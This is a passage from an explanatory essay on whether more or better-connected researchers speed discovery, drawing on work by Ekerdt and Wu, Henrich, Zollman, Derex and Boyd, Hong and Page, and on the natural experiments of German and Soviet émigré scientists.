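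Opportunity matters in Finland too, even though income inequality there is low and social mobility is high. Aghion and colleagues found that a high IQ raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor more if his father was richer. They take this as a sign that some talented people from poorer families never become inventors.

Training differs even among people who have reached graduate school. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026), in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, found that economists from the top eight US PhD programs produced 60 to 75 percent more publications, adjusted for impact, than comparable graduates of other US programs. This advantage is about as large as the citation gap between Olympiad contestants one standard deviation apart, although the fields and measures differ. A population of able agents without good training could therefore lose much of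 what its ability would otherwise add.

### A modest rise in human ability

Bostrom lists several ways to make people somewhat more able: better education and infant nutrition, less pollution, drugs that improve memory or concentration, and genetic selection. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) examined selection in which parents using in vitro fertilization choose among their embryos with the help of genetic predictions of intelligence. They describe human capital as a major input to scientific progress. They expect embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" impacts over 50 years, though larger effects could accumulate over several generations.

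*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 9 IQ points, or 0.6 of a standard deviation. This upper bound is based on the share of variation in intelligence that common genetic variants could explain in data from around 2016. A gain of that size would multiply the number of selected children who are more than four standard deviations above the current mean by more than ten. If a tenth of all parents did this, the generation's average IQ would rise by less than one point, but the number of people above that threshold would nearly double.

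The effect would not be drastic, because the children would need 25 years or more to become researchers, and even then most of their colleagues would be from older generations. The extra points would also have to improve research ability and not just test scores. Even if total research effort doubled, which is a generous assumption, the formula in the previous section implies that a century of progress would still take about 83 years.

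### The declining average ability of researchers

If the most able people go into research first, the profession has to recruit less able people as it grows, and average ability falls. Part of the measured decline in research productivity would then reflect less able researchers rather than harder problems. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates the size of this effect in the United States. The number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labor force grew from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

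Nobody has measured researchers' ability over that whole period, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. They reasoned that people who switch into or out of research are those for whom the choice was close. In survey data for 2013 to 2015, researchers who had switched earned about 6 percent less than those who stayed in research, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. Researchers' earnings have also become more unequal since 1960, as we would expect if the profession had kept its strong members and added weaker ones.

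Ekerdt and Wu use a model that combines these patterns with people's choices about college and careers, and estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. In a 2026 appendix, they put the decline at 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. Almost all of the decline comes from the expansion of college education. Research now employs a smaller share of graduates than in 1960, but there are far more graduates.

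Other evidence points in the same direction. Ekerdt and Wu compared two groups of Americans whom government surveys began following in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more widely spread scores on a standard aptitude test, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s attracted about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu note that the citation gap might partly reflect differences in experience, including the growing amount new inventors have to learn.

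Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average wage. Ekerdt and Wu argue that this doesn't correct for declining ability, because the average wage falls when less able people enter. Suppose ten researchers earn $100 each, and ten newcomers with half their ability earn $50 each. Total spending is $1,500 and the average wage is $75, so the measure gives 20 researchers, although their combined ability equals that of only 15 researchers of the original ability.

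If the number of researchers rose sixfold while growth in total factor productivity stayed about the same, each researcher's contribution fell to about a sixth. A halving of average ability explains a factor of two, which leaves a factor of three for everything else. Ekerdt and Wu's data imply a difficulty exponent β of 1.8 before correcting for the decline in ability. The correction makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which implies a β of about 1. At that value, a fixed number of equally able researchers would add a constant amount of knowledge every year.

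The estimate is uncertain because it relies heavily on earnings. According to the 2026 appendix, it is particularly sensitive to how much earnings inequality grew among researchers and other graduates. Earnings inequality also grew among workers without degrees, though by less, and the selection of researchers can't explain that growth. If whatever caused it also widened the gaps among researchers, their average ability fell by less than half.

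If this result is even roughly right, average ability among researchers fell because research drew on a larger share of the population. It would not fall if the population grew and that share stayed the same, or if the new researchers were copies of an equally able AI system. Past declines in research productivity therefore overstate how quickly returns would diminish in those cases.

### Replacing an exceptional researcher

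Ekerdt and Wu's model, like most growth models, adds up researchers' abilities, so two equally able researchers contribute as much as one who is twice as able. How far numbers can make up for lower ability depends on whether this holds in practice.

The best argument that it does hold treats research as a search in which only one person has to succeed. Suppose an exceptional researcher has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem in a year and an ordinary one has a 1 percent chance. Then 23 ordinary researchers working independently are more likely to solve it than the exceptional one. If the ordinary researcher's chance is 0.01 percent, it takes more than 2,200 of them, which a large enough population can still supply. The many simultaneous discoveries in the history of science support this view, since they show that someone else was often close behind.

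But the calculation assumes that the researchers succeed or fail independently. Researchers with the same training may all overlook the same idea, and identical copies of one agent are especially likely to. If there is a 90 percent chance that a problem needs an idea none of them would ever have, adding more of them cannot raise the chance of success above 10 percent. This is one reason some theorists hold that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best problem-solvers.

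The best argument for the other side is that some discoveries require one mind to get many difficult steps right. If a proof has ten steps, and an exceptional mathematician gets each one right 90 percent of the time and an ordinary one 50 percent, the exceptional mathematician completes the proof about 35 percent of the time and the ordinary one about 0.1 percent. A less than twofold advantage at each step becomes a roughly 350-fold advantage overall. This would explain why Olympiad medalists stood out much more in the rarest achievements than in the number of papers they wrote.

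The Olympiad data can't settle whether exceptional mathematicians are replaceable, though. In a 2019 draft, Agarwal and Gaule credited exceptional teenagers with "an irreplaceable ability to create new ideas". The abstract of the published version calls them "especially capable" instead, but still concludes that other mathematicians could not easily replace their lost work. Agarwal and Gaule compared what different people produced, which doesn't tell us what the others would have produced if the exceptional ones had been absent. Prizes are especially poor evidence, because juries award only a few Fields Medals every four years, and other people would have won those medals if every Olympiad gold medalist had gone into banking. Cases in which scientists died, emigrated or lost their posts offer a more direct test.

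How easily ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one also depends on whether they can share partial results. If ten ordinary mathematicians each attempt the whole proof alone, the chance that at least one finishes it is about 1 percent. Suppose instead that all ten attempt each step, recognize a correct answer when one of them finds it, and move on to the next step together. If their attempts are independent, they complete the proof 99 percent of the time, far more often than the exceptional mathematician working alone.

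## How communication helps or hinders a group's discoveries

Ten ordinary mathematicians can finish a ten-step proof if they share every correct step, even though each would probably fail alone. That calculation assumes that everyone immediately hears about and recognizes each correct step, and that their attempts stay independent. In real groups, news of one person's success also changes what the others try next, so communication can narrow a group's search as well as speed it up.

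### What groups gain from sharing

Researchers who share their failures avoid repeating them. Suppose that one of 100 methods solves a problem and each method takes a month to test. Ten researchers who test the methods in random order, without telling each other what failed, need 9.6 months on average before one of them succeeds. If they divide up the list, they need 5.5 months. Dividing the list makes this kind of search less than twice as fast, however many researchers take part.

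Combining partial results can achieve far more, as it does for the mathematicians. Many inventions are also combinations. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) gives the examples of the bench vise, which joins a screw to a lever, and the wheelbarrow, which joins a lever to a wheel. If two isolated groups each have ten different inventions, each group can form 45 pairs. Once the groups meet, they can form 190 pairs from all 20 inventions.

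Other people also catch mistakes. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a brief survey, describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved logic and word puzzles much more often than individuals did. Even on the two puzzles that nobody solved, most suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. In a 1924 experiment on guessing weights, the average of a group's guesses was more accurate than individual guesses, and larger groups did better. Averaging works because random errors cancel out, so it doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction.

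Finally, groups let their members specialize. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one doctor, and doctors learn most techniques from colleagues much faster than they could invent them. However, adding members doesn't always help. In a 1952 experiment with puzzles like "twenty questions", groups outperformed individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

### Henrich's model of lost skills

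Knowledge can also disappear if too few people learn it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled a population of N people who each try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them end up worse than that person, because copying is imperfect. A few end up better through luck or experiment, and the more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. In the model, average skill changes each generation by:

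−a + b · (0.577 + ln N)

Here a is the skill that a typical learner loses in copying, b measures how much learners' results vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the population. (The number 0.577 comes from the formula for the average of the best of N random draws from the curve that Henrich used.) Skill grows if the population is above a certain size and declines if it is below it. That size rises very steeply with the difficulty of copying:

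| Copying loss relative to variation (a/b) | Population needed to maintain the skill |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A small population can therefore keep its simple skills while losing its hardest ones. Above the threshold, each additional person helps less, because every doubling of the population adds the same amount to the rate of improvement. If a/b is 5, a million people improve their skills less than four times as fast as a thousand people. Kremer's model of population and technology implies a thousandfold difference, although skill in Henrich's model is not measured on the same scale as the stock of ideas in Kremer's.

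Henrich designed the model to explain why technology was so simple in Tasmania, one of the isolated regions that Kremer compared. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had also lost some of their earlier technology. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by 15 to one 4,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had vanished. Fish bones disappeared from the record at around the same time, but some archaeologists doubt that Tasmanians ever fished, since the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

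Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this explanation. They point out that bone points are the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If the population had become too small to maintain its hardest skills, it should have lost baskets and canoes before bone points.

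They also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best practitioner. In their simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears if learners copy only their parents or only the most common behavior.

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) replied that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change a tenth as fast, but the population needed to maintain them is the same. The reply also cited evidence that people learn first from their parents and later switch to someone more successful. This answers much of the theoretical objection, but it doesn't explain why Tasmanians gave up an easy skill and kept harder ones, which Henrich and colleagues left to a separate paper.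 *Reply to Henrich et al* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) still called the Tasmanian effect a red herring.

### Evidence on group size

If larger populations can maintain more complex technology, they should tend to have more tools and more complicated ones. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested this while also considering another explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two found an effect of population size.

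*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, compares fishing tools on ten Pacific island groups. Kline and Boyd counted the tools in use around the time of early European contact and scored each by its number of working parts. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited bamboo crab trap scored 16. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii's population was 250 times as large, and it had between five and six times as many kinds of tool.

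Mark Collard, a critic of Henrich's model, also found an effect of population size in 40 small food-producing societies. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), population size explained 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the number of parts. Population size remained the only significant predictor when the analysis included the risk of food shortage.

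Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no effect of population size on artifact complexity. Henrich and colleagues argue that these studies used the wrong measure of population. Their model depends on how many people share information, and a band of 200 people that trades with its neighbors may belong to a network of thousands. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a missing correlation could always reflect contacts that nobody recorded. Islands are easier to study because the sea limits contact, but *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* contests even the Pacific island data.

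Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies have more specialists. If specialization explains their better tools, the correlation between population size and tools doesn't support Henrich's account of lost skills. This objection matters less for whether a large population of agents would discover more, because such a population could also specialize.

Experiments can test the effect of group size more directly. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* describes one in which Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) asked 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or 16. The students watched a video on how to draw an arrowhead or a more complex fishing net, then had 15 trials to draw tools that earned them virtual food. Between trials, they could see the other members' scores and study how a tool was made. Larger groups were more likely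 to keep both kinds of tool, and their tools were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve.

*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalyzed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a person working alone would have had an 80 percent chance of ending up with the simple arrowhead. If members chose independently, a pair would have a 36 percent chance of including at least one net-maker, and a group of 16 a 97 percent chance. The groups' results did not differ significantly from what independent choices would produce. So large groups preserved the net mainly because they contained more people who might make one, and there is only weak evidence that their members were individually better at making it.

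Other experiments have used different tasks. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found more cultural accumulation in larger groups. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (2020), Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments from four research groups that support an effect of group size, and cite two that don't.

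One of the exceptions is *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), in which Fay and colleagues had participants build paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants. People with more predecessors saw better planes, but planes flew further over the generations only when each person had a single predecessor. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra information overwhelmed participants' working memory. Derex and Mesoudi object that participants had to spend a minute and a half on each predecessor, in random order, and could not choose to study the best one. But people in a group that communicates a lot and filters little are in a similar position.

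Most of these experiments test whether a group can retain a skill. Losing skills is a less serious problem for researchers who publish their methods, although written instructions do not capture everything a skilled experimenter knows. For these researchers, it matters more whether communication helps them make discoveries.

### Early agreement on the worse option

Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) uses a simple model to show how sharing evidence can mislead a group. In the model, doctors have an established treatment that works for half of their patients and a new one that works for either 55 or 45 percent, but they don't know which. Each doctor starts with some confidence that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is better. After each round, the doctors update their confidence based on their own results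 and those of the colleagues they are connected to, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Because they already know how well the old treatment works, they learn only from trials of the new one.

Suppose that the new treatment is better, and that three doctors are each 70 percent confident of this. Each success with the new treatment raises a doctor's odds in its favor by a factor of 55/45, and each failure lowers them by the same factor, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. Once failures outnumber successes by five, her confidence drops below one half and she returns to the old treatment. If all three doctors do this, nobody tests the new treatment again, so the mistake is permanent.

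If the doctors pool every result as it arrives, they all give up together if failures ever lead by five, and the chance of that is (45/55)^5, or 37 percent. If they never communicate, each doctor still has a 37 percent chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only 5 percent (0.37 cubed). In the other 95 percent of cases, at least one doctor continues and eventually has enough evidence that it would convince the others if they compared notes then.

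Zollman simulated larger groups and found that they agreed fastest when everyone saw everyone else's results. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbors, took longer but were more likely to settle on the better option.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman applied a version of the model to the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. Zollman found that a group can keep some members investigating such an idea by limiting communication or by including members with strong initial opinions. If it does both, however, its members may go on disagreeing and never reach the truth. He concluded that groups benefit from disagreement that lasts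 for a while and then ends.

The ulcer case fits the model imperfectly. The doctors in the model go wrong because of an unlucky run of results, but bad luck doesn't plausibly explain why researchers missed a common bacterium in 1,000 people. The usual explanation is that they used a stain that didn't show it. Pooling more data with the same flaw would not have helped.

For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran the model with many other settings. Limited communication helped only in a small part of the range they tried, where the group was small, its members collected little data in each round and the two options were close in quality. In the rest of the range, fully connected groups were about as reliable as less connected ones, and faster.

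In the example of the doctors, if three doctors treat ten patients each before they pool their results, there is a 7 percent chance that the first round alone makes them all abandon the better treatment. With ten doctors and 100 patients each, the chance falls to about one in 2,400. With three doctors and ten patients each, but a new treatment that works for either 80 or 20 percent of patients, it falls to about one in 19,000. A large population that pools its data would rarely reject a good idea because of bad luck alone, if enough members try it before anyone draws conclusions.

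### Problems with many local peaks

Zollman's doctors choose between two options, but most research involves searching through many. Theorists often picture this search as a landscape in which each location is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. A simple problem has a landscape with one peak, and anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach it. The landscape of a complex problem is rugged, with many peaks of different heights, so someone who only walks uphill may get stuck on a low one, and a group that copies its most successful member may get stuck there together.

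David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated 100 agents on a landscape of this kind. In each round, an agent copied its best neighbor's solution if that was better than its own. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own. Agents in networks that spread information quickly had better solutions at first but worse ones in the end, because they all copied good early solutions before anyone could develop the alternatives.

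Winter Mason and Duncan Watts then tested the idea with people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012) and found the opposite. Groups of 16 searched a map for the best place to drill for oil, and each player could see the choices and results of three others. The networks differed in how quickly information could spread across the group. Groups with faster networks did better even on maps where the best place was hard to find. Since every player saw exactly three others, the experiment doesn't show how a fully connected group would have done.

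Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. Players could drill anywhere on the map at any time, so even a group stuck on a low peak could find a better one with a single lucky guess. In technology, people often can't reach a better solution until they've made several earlier discoveries.

To test this, Derex and Boyd designed a game in which players mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virus. One mixture produced a new ingredient, A1, and another produced B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those with B1 to B2 and then B3. The best remedies required both A3 and B3, so the group had to develop both lines of research and then combine them. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, in groups of six.

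In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each of the 72 trials. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's remedies, but in the second half of the game they occasionally visited another pair.

| | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered A3 | 50% | 92% |
| Discovered B3 | 33% | 67% |
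| Discovered both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but on average their remedies stopped improving after only 35 trials. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery almost 70 percent of the time, so everyone soon followed the same line of research. The other line then seemed not worth pursuing, because its early remedies scored worse than those players already had. Every partially connected group that discovered both A3 and B3 went on to combine them. With 12 groups of each kind, a difference of seven to zero would arise by chance only about one time in 200.

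The design favored separation because combining two lines of research was the only way to reach the best result and nobody could forget an ingredient. Derex and Boyd acknowledge that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose skills and innovate more slowly. Derex, Perreault and Boyd modeled this trade-off in *Divide and conquer* (2018) and found that knowledge accumulates fastest at an intermediate level of separation.

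Derex and Mesoudi point out that hunter-gatherers live in groups of this kind, with close ties within a camp and looser ties to other camps. In two hunter-gatherer populations, adults interacted with more than 300 others of the same sex over a lifetime, compared with about 20 for a male chimpanzee. Simulations suggest that such networks speed up innovation, but these simulations leave out the risk of losing skills.

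### Diversity and ability

Derex and Boyd's players began with the same information, and separating them created the variety. A group can also start with variety if its members think differently. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, argued that these differences can matter more than the members' individual ability.

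In Hong and Page's simulation, a problem is a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checks the positions that many steps ahead and moves if the new position has a higher value. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can find a higher value. Hong and Page compared a group of the ten agents that performed best alone with a group of ten chosen at random. The random group reached an average of about 94.5 and the best agents about 92.6, because the best agents used similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places.

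Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

- An agent never makes a solution worse.
- No agent can always find the best solution alone.
- For every solution except the best, at least one type of agent can improve it.
- A single type of agent performs best on average.

A very large pool of agents drawn at random, with every type having some chance of selection, will contain so many copies of the best type that a group of top performers will consist entirely of them. By assumption, these agents all get stuck at the same points. A random group of the same size, if large enough, will almost certainly include every type. One of its members can then always make the next improvement, so the random group never gets stuck and performs better.

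The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) attacked the theorem and its popularity in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She found that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails when two solutions have the same value. An extra assumption repairs it, but she argued that the repaired theorem is trivial because it compares copies of an agent who sometimes fails with a group that, by assumption, cannot fail. She also attributed the simulation's result to the groups' randomness, not their diversity.

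Daniel Singer (2019) replied to the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, arguing that random selection helps in the simulation because it produces groups whose members use different methods. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) varied the landscape. In the original simulation, neighboring positions have unrelated values, so an agent's success on one problem does little to predict its success on the next. On smoother landscapes, where expertise carries over between problems, groups of the best agents can do better than random groups.

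Thompson is right that the theorem proves very little about teams of people, who are never exact copies of each other. It applies much better to copied AI systems, which may all overlook the same idea. Sharing results would not help them, because none would have anything different to contribute. But in research fields where expertise carries over, it would be a mistake to give up much ability for variety.

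### The collective intelligence factor

Some groups may also be better at working together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind these results general intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for an equivalent in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in their scores.

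This factor was only weakly related to the intelligence of a group's average member or its smartest one. It was more strongly related to how well members read emotions from photographs of people's eyes and how evenly they shared the conversation. If this finding extends to research, improving how people work together might help a group more than recruiting smarter people.

Later studies raised doubts. For *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies and found that members' individual IQs accounted for most of the differences between groups. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalyzed earlier data and concluded that the evidence for a single general factor was weak.

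Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) answered with *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, which combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group collaborated predicted it better than its members' individual skill did. This is the largest body of data on the question. However, Woolley helped produce it, and the dispute is about methods as much as sample size.

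Both sides' results provide little evidence about discovery by a large population. The groups worked together briefly on tasks that needed no special knowledge, and in most studies they had at most a handful of members. Scientists can also read a stranger's paper without having to take turns in a conversation.

### When more communication speeds discovery

How closely connected a group should be depends on how hard its ideas are to pass on. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that hard-to-learn skills may need dense networks, because people need several demonstrations and several attempts to learn them. The same may be true when results are noisy, since people hesitate to adopt an unproven method that only one colleague recommends. Ideas that are easy to copy and judge spread quickly even through a few connections, and they are the most likely to crowd out alternatives.

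Reliably testing each result is therefore only a partial safeguard. It would protect Zollman's doctors, who give up on the new treatment because they misjudge it. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups would not have been helped, because their players had accurate scores throughout. The players were right that the neglected line of research gave worse remedies at the time, but they could not have known what it would lead to.

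The timing of communication matters as well as the amount. Separate teams can develop different approaches first and compare them later, as the pairs did in the virus game. This works only if teams make discoveries faster than news travels between them. Otherwise, the first good idea reaches everyone before a second approach exists. The teams must also be large enough to make progress on their own.

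The effect of communication also depends on how researchers use the information. In the earlier example of 100 researchers and 100 open problems, dividing up the problems raised the number solved from about 63 to 100. If news of the ten most exciting problems instead leads all the researchers to work on those, they solve only ten. The same communication can therefore raise or lower the duplication exponent λ in the ideas production function.

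Large populations have an advantage here because they can keep people working on unpopular ideas with a smaller share of their members. If one of Zollman's doctors kept testing the new treatment regardless of the results so far, and shared what she found, the group could not stay wrong forever. She would be a third of a group of three, whereas a population of a million researchers could assign 10,000 people, or 1 percent, to neglected ideas and leave the rest free to pursue whatever looks best. Finding people willing to do this is difficult, since they would usually have less to show for their work than their colleagues.

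## What happened when scientists joined, left or were cut off from a community

Models and laboratory games can show how extra members or better connections might help a group, but not how much they help working scientists. Wars, deaths, laws and political collapses provide more direct evidence, because they have suddenly added scientists to a community, removed them or cut them off from each other. Cause and effect are usually hard to separate because scientists choose when to move and whom to work with, but these events forced the changes on them.

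Economists study such events by comparing the people or fields they affected with similar ones they largely spared. If output rises by 20 percent in the affected fields and by 5 percent elsewhere, they attribute the difference to the event. This removes influences common to both groups, such as the general growth of science. However, if researchers moved from the spared fields to the affected ones, the comparison would show a large gain even though total discovery had not changed.

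### German chemists in the United States

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics from German universities in 1933, and from Austrian ones after annexing Austria in 1938. About 2,400 German Jewish academics had fled by 1944. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines how the chemists among them affected American invention. It compares US inventors' patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists.

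Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Those fields might have been about to grow in the United States anyway, so Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, since American demand did not influence whom the Nazis dismissed. The increase was again substantial.

The gain came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to these fields, not from inventors already working in them. Some of these people might otherwise have patented something in another field, so total invention probably rose by less than the comparison suggests. Patents are at least a reasonable measure here, because chemical inventions are exceptionally well suited to patent protection, as the three economists explain in a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank.

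### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the Soviet period, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with Western ones. The authorities opened their foreign mail and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. The two communities developed different specialties. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

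Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, followed 29,392 American mathematicians and compared those who had worked in Soviet specialties with those who had not. The Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States were unusually able, publishing an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times the American average.

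Nevertheless, Americans in the Soviet specialties became less productive. Borjas and Doran estimate that someone whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix exactly would have published 2.2 fewer papers over those 17 years, a loss of about a third of the average American's output. Few people were that exposed. On a scale where 1 is an exact match and 0 is no relationship, the average American thesis advisor scored only 0.09. Among the most exposed quarter of Americans, the number of highly cited papers fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this loss, but they didn't produce more highly cited papers than before. (They may also have been unusual to begin with, since nobody assigned co-authors at random.)

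Young mathematicians suffered most. For those in the first ten years of their careers, working in exactly the same specialties as the Soviet mathematicians roughly tripled the chance that they would stop publishing in any given year. There were few extra jobs. PhD-granting departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, while the leading research departments shrank. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all refused.

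To find out whether American mathematics as a whole gained, Borjas and Doran estimated what the existing mathematicians would have produced if the émigrés had not come. They made one estimate from careers before 1992 and another from the whole period. These are the yearly totals:

| Measure | Expected without émigrés | Actual, Americans | Actual, émigrés | Difference in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
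| Papers, 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 |
| Papers, 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +284 |
| Citations, 1992–2008 | 38,195 | 36,668 | 2,945 | +1,418 |

None of the three differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers roughly replaced the ones that Americans no longer wrote. The first row supports this, because its margin of error is small enough to rule out that all 371 of the émigrés' papers were a net gain. The second row's margin is too large to rule that out. The figures are therefore better evidence of crowding out in the 1990s than of a permanent failure to grow.

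The totals also leave out everyone who first published after 1989, including any young researchers whom the émigrés drew into mathematics. Borjas and Doran studied students separately. Students with a Soviet advisor later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but students whose American advisors worked on Soviet specialties published less. The second group was much larger, so by a rough calculation the average student published slightly less. This calculation leaves out any change in the number of students.

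The number of published papers is also a poor measure of discovery when journal space is limited. If journals print a fixed number of papers, more good results will push out weaker ones, so the average paper should improve while the total stays the same. Citations were about 4 percent higher than expected, although this could easily be chance.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Neither found that newcomers made people already in the field more productive. The chemists increased invention by attracting new people to it, and Borjas and Doran's totals exclude new people by design.

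The remaining difference probably depends on how easily each field could expand. A patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants in a year, and a company that sees a profit in a new branch of chemistry can hire more chemists, but a mathematics department usually has to wait for someone to leave before it can hire. Antisemitism made it difficult for the German refugees to find work at American universities, as Moser and colleagues describe in their summary for the Cato Institute. But other people could follow the refugees into their fields without a university post.

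This explanation is plausible, but the two cases also differ in decade, discipline and measure of output. A direct test would compare two similar groups of newcomers, one in a field that could grow and one in a field that couldn't.

### Universities that lost scientists

The Nazi dismissals also let researchers study the places that lost people. Some German science departments lost many of their scientists and others few, and Allied bombing later destroyed some departments' facilities and spared others. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger used both events to compare the importance of people and buildings.

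Losing 10 percent of its human capital lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. If output follows a normal curve, this would move a median department to about the 42nd percentile. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move it to the 48th. Departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others.

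Because Waldinger measured the output of departments, these figures overstate the loss to science as a whole. When a chemist fled to the United States and continued to work there, a German department lost research that chemistry as a whole may not have lost. The comparison with buildings may also be out of date, since many fields now depend on equipment that costs far more than anything a university owned in the 1940s.

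A department can decline because the people who remain do worse, or because it cannot replace those who left. Waldinger's earlier work on the same dismissals suggests that the second explanation matters more. According to Borjas and Doran, he found that doctoral students suffered when they lost an eminent mentor, while colleagues who stayed were as productive as before.

### The early deaths of star scientists

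Scientists who die, unlike those who emigrate, stop competing with their former colleagues. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

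Azoulay and colleagues used software to find papers on topics similar to each star's recent work, and treated each cluster as a subfield. They compared 3,076 subfields whose star had died with 31,142 whose star was still alive. They matched the living stars to the dead ones by age and by how often other scientists cited their papers.

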